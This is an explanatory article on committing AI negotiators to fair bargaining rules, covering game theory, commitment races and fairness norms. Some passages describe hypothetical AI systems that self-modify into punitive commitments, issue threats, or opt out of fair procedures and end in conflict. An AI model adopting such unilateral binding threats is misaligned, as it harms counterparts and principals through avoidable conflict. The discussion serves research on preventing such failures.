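# Binding AI Negotiators to Fair Bargaining in Advance

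## Bargaining, commitment and delegation to an AI system

Binding an AI negotiator to fair bargaining in advance means setting a rule, before it meets any counterpart, about what it may demand, accept or refuse. An AI negotiator is an AI system that makes, accepts or refuses offers for a principal, who may be its developer, an overseer or a user. Proposals for such rules address the risk that two negotiators working for different principals will hold to incompatible demands. If they do, there is no deal, and each principal may lose more than it would have lost by giving way. Most of the ideas come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

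### The bargaining problem

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) describes a bargaining situation as one in which two individuals can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. Suppose that A and B can divide 100 units of some good if they agree on the shares, and that each gets nothing otherwise. The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs that some agreement would produce, such as (50, 50), (70, 30) or (40, 40), the last of which wastes 20 units. The disagreement point is what the parties get without an agreement, here (0, 0). *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) formally defines a bargaining problem as a feasible set F together with a disagreement point d = (d₁, d₂), and a bargaining solution as a rule that selects one point of F.

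Strictly, the numbers in F are utilities, which measure how much each party values an outcome. The example assumes that each additional unit is worth as much to its owner as the last. Nash also allowed the parties to agree on a lottery. For example, A and B could toss a coin for the whole 100, which gives each an expected value of 50.

A move from (40, 40) to (50, 50) is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. No Pareto improvement is possible from (50, 50), because one party can gain only if the other loses. The agreements that can't be improved in this way form the Pareto frontier, which in this example is all the pairs that add up to 100. Every agreement on the frontier between its two end points is better for both parties than no agreement, but A and B rank these agreements in opposite order. A bargaining failure is an outcome that every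 party likes less than some available agreement. The clearest example is when the parties walk away with (0, 0).

### Demands that collide

To explain how two parties arrive at one of several possible agreements, Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, modelled the steps of the negotiation as a game in which each side acts independently. In the Nash demand game, A and B each name a share without seeing the other's. If the two shares add up to 100 or less, each party gets what it named. If they add up to more, both get the disagreement payoff.

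Suppose B names 40. A then does best by naming 60, since 61 would get A nothing and 59 would get A one unit less. B's best answer to 60 is 40, so (60, 40) is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by departing alone. So is every other pair that adds up to exactly 100, including (50, 50) and (99, 1). (100, 100) is also an equilibrium, because no reply to a demand for everything earns more than zero. Each party should fit its demand to the other's, but neither can tell from the theory what the other will demand. If A expects a split of 60 to 40 while B expects 45 to 55, they name 60 and 55 and both get nothing.

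The game of Chicken reduces this to two choices. Its name comes from a dare in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Let each party either insist on 60 units or yield, and let two yielding parties split the units evenly. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A insists** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

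Textbook versions use other numbers (Baumann has 3, 3 for mutual yielding, 1 and 4 when only one side insists, and 0, 0 for the crash), but the order of preference is the same. Baumann notes that greed, but not fear, can lead a player of Chicken to be aggressive. A player who insists gains an extra 10 units if the other side yields but loses 40 if the other side also insists.

If A thinks B will insist with probability p, yielding is worth 50 − 10p to A and insisting is worth 60 − 60p, so insisting is better whenever p is below one fifth. If each party is more than 80 per cent sure that the other will yield, both insist and both get zero, although each acted sensibly on a false belief about the other.

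### The power to bind oneself

One party can resolve this uncertainty by binding itself to terms that the other then has good reason to accept. In the classic account, *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling held that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. If he merely announces that he will pay no more than that, the seller won't believe him, because she knows it is false. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which exceeds the house's value to him. His statement is now true, and a seller who still gains at $16,000 has good reason to accept.

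A commitment, in this sense, is a step taken now that removes or penalises some of one's later options. In the Chicken table, if A can delete the option of yielding and let B see the deletion, B can choose only between 40 and zero, so B takes 40 and A gets 60. This works only if B learns of the step before choosing and A cannot reverse it. A commitment that nobody knows about only reduces A's flexibility. Schelling pointed out that his own house buyer only weakly meets the second condition, because the seller can find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet.

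Commitment becomes risky when both parties can bind themselves to a demand. Schelling imagined people bargaining by letter in a culture where a certain oath is absolutely binding once signed. If A signs and posts a final demand, B may sign another before receiving it. If the two demands are incompatible, no sale takes place, although both parties would have preferred almost any price in the bargaining range to no sale. Both know of this risk beforehand, but they also know that the first firm demand to arrive wins, so each has a reason to hurry. This is the basis of what the literature calls a commitment race.

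Economists have disagreed about how serious the risk of impasse is. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) contrasts Schelling, who expected impasse, with Nash, who used a demand game with some outside uncertainty to argue for an efficient agreement. The model in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) gives results closer to Schelling's view. When binding commitments cost little and never fail, three outcomes survive the repeated removal of strategies that are worse whatever the other side does. One party takes the whole surplus in two of these outcomes, and conflict is highly probable in the third.

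In a laboratory experiment, Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs divide 12 euros. One player proposed a split and the other accepted or refused it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. When only responders could commit beforehand to a minimum share, self-interested responders would have been expected to demand 10 euros, but they asked for about half. When both players could commit at the same time, both chose about half, and in the late rounds pairs wasted almost no money. The ordinary game without advance commitments was markedly less efficient. This is evidence that advance commitments need not prevent agreement, but a small sum of cash has an obvious midpoint, and parties to a dispute over territory or patents may disagree about where the middle lies.

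### Bargaining through an agent

Delegation is one of the oldest ways to make a commitment hold. Schelling described a buyer's agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot lawfully meet again for months. The agent cannot offer more, and if the seller knows this, the board's inability to meet helps the board get a lower price. Schelling also noted that an agent's own interests can make a threat more credible. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it insures because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

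An AI negotiator fits the same pattern, since the principal fixes a policy first and the system then bargains by it. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, distinguish two ways this can go wrong. In a control failure, an agent does not act on its principal's preferences, either because it has other objectives or because it lacks the competence. In a cooperation failure, the agents serve their principals but still produce a bad result together, as when two self-driving cars choose the same fast road and cause congestion. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when every agent shares its principal's preferences and plays its best response, some games have a single equilibrium in which the principals fall short of the best attainable welfare by an arbitrarily large amount. A developer could therefore make its negotiator fully loyal and capable and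 still see it fail to reach a deal.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give an example in which two AI assistants must agree on a time for their principals to meet. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get zero. Each assistant is a program that can read the other's code before it chooses. Suppose each principal thinks the other will probably send a flexible program, which gives way if the other assistant always insists on its own favourite slot and otherwise holds out for its own. The best reply to a flexible program is one that always insists, so both principals send one and they don't meet. The assistants' ability to read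 each other's code doesn't prevent this, because each principal settled on a program before seeing the other's.

Delegation may also make people bargain more fairly. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review article, cites work in which people acted more fairly in bargaining games when they played through a programmed agent than when they played in person. This gives some reason to hope that principals who must choose a policy in advance will choose a fair one, though the participants were programming simple agents for a game with little at stake.

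A developer can bind an AI negotiator to a fair-bargaining rule in several ways. It can reward the system in training for following the rule until it does so without prompting. It can include the rule in the instructions the system receives before each negotiation. It can put ordinary software between the system and the counterpart to block any offer or acceptance that breaks the rule. Or it can publish the rule and let outsiders audit whether the deployed system follows it.

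Ways of committing an AI negotiator differ in how hard they are to undo and how easily the other party can see them. An instruction is easy to read and to replace, while a trained disposition is harder to remove and harder to show to anyone. Training also shapes how a system bargains even when the developer has no bargaining rule in mind. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) cites a 2017 experiment in which an agent trained by trial and error on negotiation tasks reached agreement with humans less often than a model that imitated human negotiators.

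Di Giovanni and Clifton expect that computer systems could become much better than people at making their inner workings legible and at making conditional commitments, for instance through smart contracts, which are agreements that software carries out automatically. Verifiable code can make a promise to be fair believable, but it can also make an aggressive demand believable, as *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, points out.

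### Other reasons why bargaining fails

Incompatible demands are only one cause of bargaining failure, and the best-known list of causes, from Fearon (1995), hardly mentions them. *Rationalist Explanations for War* examines why states fight when both would be better off agreeing to the likely result without fighting. Fearon imagined two parties dividing $100, each of whom can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

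Fearon's first explanation is private information and a motive to misrepresent it. If each side is certain of victory, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. They could compare what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength. His second explanation is that a state may be unable to bind itself to a promise. A state that is growing stronger cannot guarantee that it will honour today's terms later, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now. He found a third explanation, that some goods such as a throne cannot be divided, less convincing because the parties can usually add side payments or draw lots. He noted that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

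None of this explains the two assistants who could not settle on a meeting. Both principals knew every payoff, and either would have kept an appointment once made. What neither knew was how firmly the other would insist. The vocabulary can mislead here, since Fearon's "commitment problem" is a shortage of binding power, while Schelling's letter-writers had too much of it. Advance commitments to fair bargaining mainly address the latter trouble, and they come in four kinds:

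- A division rule commits the negotiator to ask for, and to accept, the share that a stated standard of fairness gives it.
- A refusal rule commits it to turn down unfair offers often enough that making them does not pay.
- A surrogate goal is an extra goal given to the negotiator so that the other side aims its threats at that goal and leaves alone what the principal values.
- A safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a notion from Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it.

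## The argument for binding an AI negotiator before it bargains

The case for setting an AI negotiator's bargaining rules in advance has five steps. Capable AI systems may be able to make commitments that others believe. If they can, they may lock in demands that add up to more than there is to share. Neither loyalty to a principal nor high intelligence prevents this. What developers decide early may persist in later systems, so waiting has a downside. Finally, developers are better placed to deal with the problem than their systems will be. Most of these steps have critics, and the last is the weakest.

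### Commitments that AI systems could make

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, recalls a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He asks the reader to imagine how badly that would have gone if she could have bound herself to anything. He argues that an AI system might come close to that ability, because a change to its code could be enough to bind it. His example is grim trigger, a rule for repeated dealings under which a single offence brings permanent retaliation.

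DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes a more ordinary route, in which an AI system hands the negotiation to a second system that must follow instructions outsiders can audit. The same technique can support cooperation, since two systems could each promise to cooperate if and only if the other has made the same promise, and each could check that the other has.

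Such commitments may not be believable, because a counterpart that reads a negotiator's instructions still has to trust that the system follows them and that nobody will replace them later. But two commitments can conflict even if neither side believes the other's. If A has committed to a demand and B thinks A is bluffing, B holds out and both lose. Systems that can bind themselves but can't prove it may therefore be more dangerous than systems that can do neither.

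Kokotajlo also considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He answers that AI systems could make more devastating threats, that some would be harder to retaliate against, and that reputation might restrain them less. He adds that people do fight, especially where no authority governs them, and that developers should want AI systems to do better than people. The point about reputation is weaker for a commercial negotiator that meets thousands of counterparts and has a reputation to protect, so the argument applies best to rare encounters with very high stakes.

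### The commitment race

Kokotajlo argues that consequentialists, which he defines as agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and give no weight to how the present situation came about, are both "bullies" and "cowards". Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to a credible threat, even if the other side created the threat to make it do so. Concern for reputation usually limits this behavior, since even a consequentialist will resist a threat if giving in would invite more threats later. But when the stakes are high enough or reputation matters little, the agent that commits first can dictate terms to the one that commits second.

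Whether an agent commits "first" here depends on which commitments it knew of when it chose, not on clock time, since each agent learns about the others and makes choices at its own pace. An agent can lose the race by thinking too much, because predicting the other side's demand is a way of learning about it. This gives each agent a reason to commit early, while it still knows little. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing or ending the game by taking the larger part of a growing pot. Both gain if they keep passing, but each would rather stop just before the other does. Similarly, agents do better collectively if they all learn more before committing, but each does better individually by committing sooner.

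Two agents that make commitments without knowing about each other can end up in disastrous conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial general intelligences (AI systems of broadly human-level ability or above) think about game theory for a while, then each modifies itself to resist bullying and punish it heavily. One defines bullying as any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution allows. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for fair division that can give different shares. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war, though neither set out to exploit anyone. If the first system's formula gives it 55 units of 100 and the second system's formula gives each of them 50, the first will consider a demand for 55 fair, but the second has bound itself to punish that demand.

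In DiGiovanni's example, two AI systems can make incompatible demands even if they agree about what is fair. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource, but the other can verify this only after a delay. During that delay, both may lock in the same demand. Faster verification would make such accidents rarer, but the system that committed first would still have an advantage.

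The Chicken table from the previous section shows when the gamble of insisting looks worthwhile. Suppose each party loses c units in a clash, on top of the lost share, and a party thinks the other will insist with probability p. Insisting is then worth 60(1 − p) − cp and yielding is worth 50 − 10p, so insisting is better whenever p is below 10/(50 + c). With no extra loss the threshold is one fifth, as before. It falls to one tenth if c is 50 and to one fiftieth if c is 450. A more damaging conflict deters more parties, but a party that is sure enough the other will yield will still insist.

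DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, frames this as a difference between what is best beforehand (ex ante) and what turns out best afterwards (ex post). An agent with unusual beliefs, or one that does not mind conflict much, may find the risk of war worth taking, even though both sides could name a deal after the war that they would have preferred.

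Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, defends using a game with a single clash, even though real parties might fight a little and then bargain again. He argues that highly destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments could rule out a second attempt, and that other realistic details, such as private information about strength, make failure more likely.

### Why a promise to back down is not enough

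A developer could try to avoid all this by giving its negotiator the rule "I will back down if our demands clash". Against a counterpart that has already locked in a demand for 60, the negotiator would get 40 by following the rule and nothing by insisting. But a counterpart that knows the rule beforehand can demand 99 and leave the negotiator with 1. Torges concludes that developers would probably find a system that accepts every agreement it is offered too exploitable to use. But if the system refuses some agreements, bargaining can fail again.

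The rule works no better if both sides adopt it. Suppose each demands 60, sees the clash, and retreats to the 40 that the other has left over. They avoid a disaster but waste 20 units. If A had demanded 90 instead, it would still have received 40, while B would have dropped to 10. And if B had asked for only 10, A would have received the full 90. A loses nothing by asking for more and sometimes gains, so the promise to back down encourages high demands on both sides.

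Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and decision theory, has proposed a more careful way to concede, which DiGiovanni's 2023 essay quotes. Each party begins with the agreement it considers fair, which might be worth 100 to each. If the other refuses, it offers an agreement worth 98 to itself and 99 to the other, then one worth 96 and 98, and so on. The two series of offers should meet somewhere in the middle unless one party has a very skewed idea of fairness. Each further offer is worth slightly less to the party holding out (100, then 99, then 98), so neither profits from starting with an inflated claim.

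DiGiovanni accepts that the procedure works if both parties agree to use it, but argues that one of them may refuse. He imagines a misaligned AI called Clippy, which is confident that a friendly AI would give way if they bargained without the procedure. Clippy expects the friendly AI to demand more once the procedure has made a costly conflict impossible, so it opts out. The friendly AI could promise to demand no more than it would have without the procedure. To make that promise believable, it would have to show how it would have behaved in a situation that never arose, which may be harder than proving an ordinary commitment.

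### Why loyalty and intelligence do not remove the problem

Most work on AI safety aims at alignment, which Torges defines as ensuring that a system tries to do, or in fact does, what its developers want. He argues that alignment does little to prevent bargaining failure, and compares the problem to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The American and Soviet governments both regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, and in that broad sense both were aligned with human values. They still came close to a war so bad that each would probably have preferred complete surrender. Torges grants that alignment would be enough if both systems had identical goals and both knew it, but he thinks this is unlikely when different developers build them.

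The analogy is limited because the crisis ended in a settlement and because incompatible demands were only part of the danger. Each government was also badly informed about the other. The theorem of Sourbut and colleagues supports the point about loyalty more clearly, since it shows that perfectly loyal agents can together produce a bad result even in a game where the players have nothing to misunderstand.

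Torges then supposes that Kennedy and Khrushchev had both been superintelligent, and argues that this would not have guaranteed a peaceful outcome either. Bargaining can still fail when several agreements are efficient and each side prefers a different one. He illustrates this with Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people would rather attend the same concert than go alone but differ over which concert. Suppose going to Stravinsky together is worth 10 to one person and 2 to the other, while going to Bach together is worth 5 and 4. Stravinsky gives the larger total, but Bach gives the more equal division. A clever person can defend either choice, but cleverness alone isn't enough to know which defence the other person will find convincing.

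The other difficulty is that the parties may not know each other's prior beliefs, meaning the probabilities each assigns before seeing any evidence. When parties hold private information, the standard solution in game theory assumes that they share this knowledge. Without it, one side may make a threat that it considers credible but the other takes for a bluff. A machine-learning system's prior could depend on the random numbers that set its starting weights, or on which opponents it met in training. Torges warns that differences in priors may last, because the evidence an agent gathers about its counterparts often fits more than one account of how they will behave.

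Some indirect evidence comes from people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Torges cites a comparison by Henrich and colleagues (2005), in which average offers were usually 42 to 48 per cent among Western university students but ranged from 25 to 57 per cent across fifteen small-scale societies. He suggests that upbringing gave people different bargaining rules, much as training might do for AI systems. Few studies test whether people then bargain less well across cultures. Most found less cooperation between cultures than within them, but Torges calls this weak evidence because the studies do not seem to have controlled carefully for distrust of strangers.

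### The objection that advanced systems would avoid the trap

One objection is that a system able to see this problem could also avoid it. DiGiovanni reports that Yudkowsky argues this by analogy with the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Theorists long took this to mean that two rational players must betray each other. Yudkowsky holds that sufficiently capable agents who understand one another can cooperate, and that people should therefore suspect a similar way out of the ultimatum game.

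*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post, gives a more detailed argument about artificial superintelligences (ASIs) that bargain at a distance by simulating one another. Its author says these systems are not under serious time pressure. Each has to commit before it reads the other's commitment, but it can decide when to read, so it can think for as long as it likes before committing to something close to what a reasonable counterpart would leave for it.

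On this account, small errors need not be ruinous. Suppose both sides commit to taking 51 per cent of a pie. Under the rule in the post, each destroys whatever the other holds above 49 per cent, then destroys a further half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. The two sides start with 50 each, fall to 49, then to 48, and settle at 47. Their demands overlap by only 2 points, but together they lose 6. The additional punishment is there because, if each side only trimmed the other back to 49, a side would lose nothing by demanding 70 in the hope of meeting someone who asked for just 30.

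The same arithmetic gives a worse result for larger errors. If both sides commit to 60, and the rule adjusts to match, each ends up with 20, which is better than nothing but much less than either would have received by yielding. The post's author expects superintelligent systems to guess each other's demands much more accurately than this.

The author had put the chance that the solution works at 75 per cent, but three days later reported a possibly fatal flaw. The scheme assumes that no intelligent agent gains by turning itself into a "rock with an ultimatum", an agent that makes one demand and responds to nothing. But an agent could add an exception to its own commitment and yield to any rock that formed without knowing about the exception. This improves its results against those rocks and does not seem to encourage more of them. If enough agents reason this way, anyone who doesn't know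 about the exceptions gains by becoming a rock, and the race may start again. The author described the flaw in reply to a commenter who had argued that refusing a rock's offer punishes the earlier decision to become one. The author thought this account might be better and remained unsure whether races end fairly, but still believed that the punishment rule would stop a small overlap from growing into a disaster.

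DiGiovanni's 2023 essay had already addressed the general form of this optimism. He distinguishes collective action problems, in which everyone agrees on a better outcome and needs only a way to reach it, from bargaining problems, in which the parties want different outcomes. The Prisoner's Dilemma, as people usually discuss it, is a collective action problem, and conditional promises can solve it because both players want the same alternative. Such promises don't determine whether two parties should divide a pie 60 to 40 or 40 to 60, so their success with collective action problems is limited evidence about bargaining problems.

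DiGiovanni also does not expect capable systems to converge on a single method of bargaining. The best method depends on the counterpart, and two systems may have developed among different counterparts. Even if both use the same theory of rational choice, they may model the situation differently or give weight to different evidence. A system may also gain enough power for a high-stakes negotiation long before it is very good at this kind of reasoning.

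He applies the same doubt to a popular proposal that each system should demand a fair share and refuse unfair offers in proportion to their unfairness. This solves the problem if everyone does it, or if everyone else adapts to those who do. But a negotiator following this policy deliberately avoids adapting to others, so that it doesn't invite exploitation, and a more aggressive counterpart may have reasoned the same way and fixed a high demand. DiGiovanni still expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, and Kokotajlo is also unsure how large the problem is. Both think the stakes are high enough to justify working on it even if the bad outcome is unlikely.

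### Choosing as if one had learned nothing

A more technical version of the optimistic view relies on updatelessness. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its situation, even when a different action now looks better. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks you for $100. On tails, he pays you $1,000, but only if he correctly predicts that you would have paid on heads. Once the coin lands heads, paying gains you nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average (half of $1,000 less half of $100), so an updateless agent pays.

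An updateless agent seems to have no need to hurry, because it can keep learning and later do whatever a wiser version of its past self would have committed it to do. DiGiovanni agrees that this could prevent careless commitments, such as insisting on one fairness formula because the agent had never heard of another. But it would not remove the incentive behind the race. Two updateless agents will each refuse to let their demand depend on the other's, since that would weaken their position. They are then back in a game of Chicken with simultaneous moves, where each insists on its demand if its prior beliefs, which need not match the other's, make the other seem likely to yield.

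A faces a trade-off between learning and leverage. If its policy responds to what it learns about B, A can avoid a crash, but B can profit by making sure that A learns of a tough demand. A policy that ignores this information gives B nothing to exploit, but it also prevents A from correcting a mistake. Learning everything first and then deciding which facts to act on doesn't remove the trade-off, because that decision must itself either respond to the facts or ignore them. Some intermediate policies may work well in practice, but agents with different starting beliefs will still differ in which facts they act on.

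Defenders of updatelessness reply that an updateless agent never has to avoid information, because it responds to each new fact as its earlier self would have wished. This is a fair reply, but it also means that the earlier self's beliefs determine how the agent bargains. If that self expected most counterparts to yield, it will have chosen a policy of insisting on its demands.

### Early decisions and later systems

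Torges thinks later systems may inherit too much for a developer to leave the whole question to them. A system that develops in competition with others may come to refuse low offers because systems that refused them did better. A system that learns from human examples may copy people's refusals. In both cases, the system may have a bargaining commitment that nobody chose. An overseer may also install a demand deliberately to get ahead of a rival.

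Inheritance would matter less if two advanced systems could notice the mismatch and agree on a common rule. Torges argues that this agreement would itself be a bargain. If one rule gives A 60 units and another gives it 50, choosing between them decides who receives 10 units. The systems would face the same dispute over any procedure for choosing the rule, so Torges describes incompatibility problems "all the way down". He thinks systems might escape this by reasoning together about which principles are acceptable to both, but he sees no guarantee that training will favour systems that reason this way.

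Torges also describes how the problem might correct itself. Two companies could release early systems that deal badly with each other, then adjust later versions until they work well together, without ever understanding what caused the problem. It helps if later systems inherit that compatibility. He thinks the chance of this depends on how quickly and smoothly AI develops, since trial and error takes time and only works if people can survive the errors.

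There is little evidence so far on whether bargaining dispositions last across generations of systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* mentions a brief report on its first tests of whether current models will make commitments that unwisely close off better options. DiGiovanni's agenda says it is unclear how well findings about current systems will carry over to future ones.

### Whether developers are better placed

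Torges's main reason for turning to developers is that they know less than their systems will about which side a standard favours. Suppose one standard for AI negotiators, X, will give A's side 70 units and B's side 30, and another, Y, will do the reverse. Far-sighted systems that know this each have 40 units at stake in the choice. But if the developers think there is only a 60 per cent chance that X favours A, and otherwise expect it to favour B by the same amount, then X is worth 54 to A (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30) and Y is worth 46. The difference is now 8 units, while failing to agree on any standard may mean a far larger loss. At even odds the difference disappears, and the developers need only pick the same standard.

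Torges adds that people dislike losses and tend to give too little weight to very large gains. Both tendencies would make developers keener to avoid a catastrophe than to secure the best possible terms. Negotiators who don't know exactly which agreements are possible also have a reason to explore together before they commit to positions. Torges suggests that developers could agree on training environments, on instructions for the people who approve a system's bargaining behaviour, or on written guidelines for high-stakes negotiations. They could also build one joint system, which would remove bargaining between systems but would probably cost more to govern.

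Even on Torges's own account, developers may still fail. He models their choice of standard as another game of Bach or Stravinsky. If one developer moves first and the others can see its choice, they do best to follow. In a close race, each may lock in its choice before seeing anyone else's, which makes the result uncertain. If developers release one version after another, each has a reason to hold out for its preferred standard, hoping its rivals will give way in the next round. In this model, agreement is close to certain only when one developer is clearly ahead.

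The benefit of ignorance is also likely to fade. As systems approach deployment, a leading company learns that it is leading and can work out which standards favor the stronger party. Ignorance also makes it easier to agree on a rule, but doesn't make the rule a good one. Kokotajlo's two systems ended up badly because they bound themselves before they understood enough, and a developer that writes an anti-bullying rule this year could make the same mistake for its future systems. The developer may also be less able than those systems to verify what others have done. Torges expects that under present methods developers will have to coordinate on training conditions, because they can't directly set the bargaining rules a trained model ends up with.

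A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay drew the opposite conclusion and proposed leaving most of these problems to AI systems, arguing that they will be good at decision theory and will know the situation they face. DiGiovanni agreed that people can safely leave some of the work to AI systems but argued against leaving all of it. This was partly because people may lock an early system into bad commitments before any better reasoner exists to advise them, and partly because a believable commitment to cooperate may take time to prepare. His example of a bad decision is training a system on the fair-demand policy with no other safeguard. His argument supports a narrower claim than Torges's, which is that developers must avoid closing off good options, whoever eventually chooses among them.

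Torges's argument also does not directly support the proposal that a developer bind its own negotiator, because his reasons for optimism concern several developers who agree on compatible systems. He considers only one purely unilateral remedy, a system that accepts everything, and rejects it. A developer acting alone would need a rule that protects its principal without inviting exploitation, even when the counterpart's developer has not made a matching choice.

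## Committing to a fair division, and disagreement about what is fair

The most direct way to bind a negotiator to fairness is to fix the share it will ask for and accept. The developer must then choose a fairness norm, a rule that picks which possible agreement is fair. Economists have proposed several norms, which pick the same agreement when the parties are in identical positions but often pick different ones otherwise. Two negotiators that each insist on a fair share can therefore fail to reach a deal if they follow different norms.

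### Four fairness norms

Let v₁ and v₂ be the payoffs of A and B under an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ their payoffs without one. An agreement is efficient if it lies on the Pareto frontier. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, list four standard norms:

- The Nash solution is the agreement with the largest product of gains, (v₁ − d₁) × (v₂ − d₂).
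- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution sets the parties' gains in proportion to the most that each could have gained. If b₁ and b₂ are their best possible payoffs, it is the efficient agreement at which (v₁ − d₁)/(v₂ − d₂) = (b₁ − d₁)/(b₂ − d₂).
- The egalitarian solution is the efficient agreement that makes the smaller of the two gains, min(v₁ − d₁, v₂ − d₂), as large as possible.
- The utilitarian solution is the agreement with the largest total, v₁ + v₂.

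Suppose A and B can reach agreements worth (0, 10), (5, 10) or (10, 0), or agree on a lottery between these, and get (0, 0) if they fail to agree. The feasible payoffs then fill the four-sided figure with these four points as corners, and the efficient agreements lie on the edge from (5, 10) to (10, 0). Along that edge v₂ = 20 − 2v₁, so B loses two units for each unit A gains.

The Nash product on this edge is v₁ × (20 − 2v₁), which is largest at v₁ = 5, where it equals 50. The total is 20 − v₁, which is also largest at v₁ = 5. The Nash and utilitarian solutions are therefore both (5, 10). The egalitarian solution gives the parties equal gains, and so does the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, because each party could get at most 10. Setting v₁ = 20 − 2v₁ shows that each gets about 6.67.

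The norms also differ in the general properties, or axioms, that they satisfy:

| | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice in the example | (5, 10) | (6.67, 6.67) | (6.67, 6.67) | (5, 10) |
| Pareto optimality: the choice is efficient | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Impartiality: swapping the parties' labels changes nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Invariance: the units of each party's payoff don't matter | yes | yes | no | no |
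| Independence: removing agreements that the norm did not pick doesn't matter | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity: extra agreements never make a party worse off | no | in part | yes | no |

Doubling every number in A's payoffs, as if A's principal had started counting in half-units, shows why invariance matters. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions still select the same real agreements as before. The egalitarian solution moves to (10, 10), which is (5, 10) in the old units, so A loses 1.67 only because its units changed. Under the utilitarian norm, every efficient agreement now has the same total, and if A's numbers are tripled instead, A gets everything. A developer that commits its negotiator to the egalitarian or utilitarian norm must also decide how to compare one party's gains with the other's, and the counterpart has to accept that comparison.

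A cap on B's payoff illustrates the last two rows. If a regulation stops B from getting more than 6.67, the agreement (6.67, 6.67) remains available, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves from there to (7.5, 5) because B's best possible payoff has dropped. Lifting the cap adds options without removing any, yet A's payoff falls from 6.67 to 5 under the Nash and utilitarian norms and from 7.5 to 6.67 under Kalai-Smorodinsky. A's payoff stays the same only under the egalitarian norm. Stastny and colleagues credit Kalai-Smorodinsky with monotonicity, but it has only a weaker form of the property, which applies when the new agreements leave each party's best possible payoff unchanged.

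Nash proved that his solution is the only one with the first four properties, provided the feasible set has no gaps or dents, which the lotteries ensure here. Anyone who also wants monotonicity must therefore give up one of the other four. People can reasonably disagree about which one, so the mathematics doesn't determine a single norm for every developer.

### When two fair demands collide

In the example, A does better under the Kalai-Smorodinsky norm and B does better under the Nash norm. If each developer binds its negotiator to the norm that favours its own side, A holds out for 6.67 and B for 10. B can get at most 6.67 if A gets 6.67, so both get nothing, even though each demand is fair under a well-known theory. A loses the 5 it would have got under the Nash norm by holding out for 1.67 more, and B loses the 6.67 it would have got under the Kalai-Smorodinsky norm by holding out for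 3.33 more.

If the developers had made the opposite choices, A would have asked for 5 and B for 6.67. These demands are compatible, and the only loss is another 3.33 that B could have had. A mismatch between norms is therefore most dangerous when each side follows the norm that favours it. A developer that picks its norm for that reason is arguably defecting while appearing fair. This problem belongs with the incentives to defect.

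Stastny and colleagues call it normative disagreement when separately trained agents follow inconsistent norms. They have in mind two companies that each train a system to negotiate and then deploy it without agreeing on a norm. Kokotajlo's story of two systems that go to war over the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky formulas is an extreme case.

Symmetric games avoid the problem. A two-player game is symmetric if, for every possible pair of payoffs (a, b), the pair (b, a) is also possible. Take a version of Bach or Stravinsky in which going to Bach together gives payoffs of (3, 2), going to Stravinsky together gives (2, 3), and going separately gives both players nothing. The players can choose between the two concerts by tossing a coin that both can see, which gives each an average of 2.5. The coin toss is the best choice under every impartial norm because it achieves the largest possible total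 and treats the players equally. The players still need a shared coin and the willingness to abide by it. Stastny and colleagues assume that willingness, reasoning that developers know stubbornness could leave them worse off.

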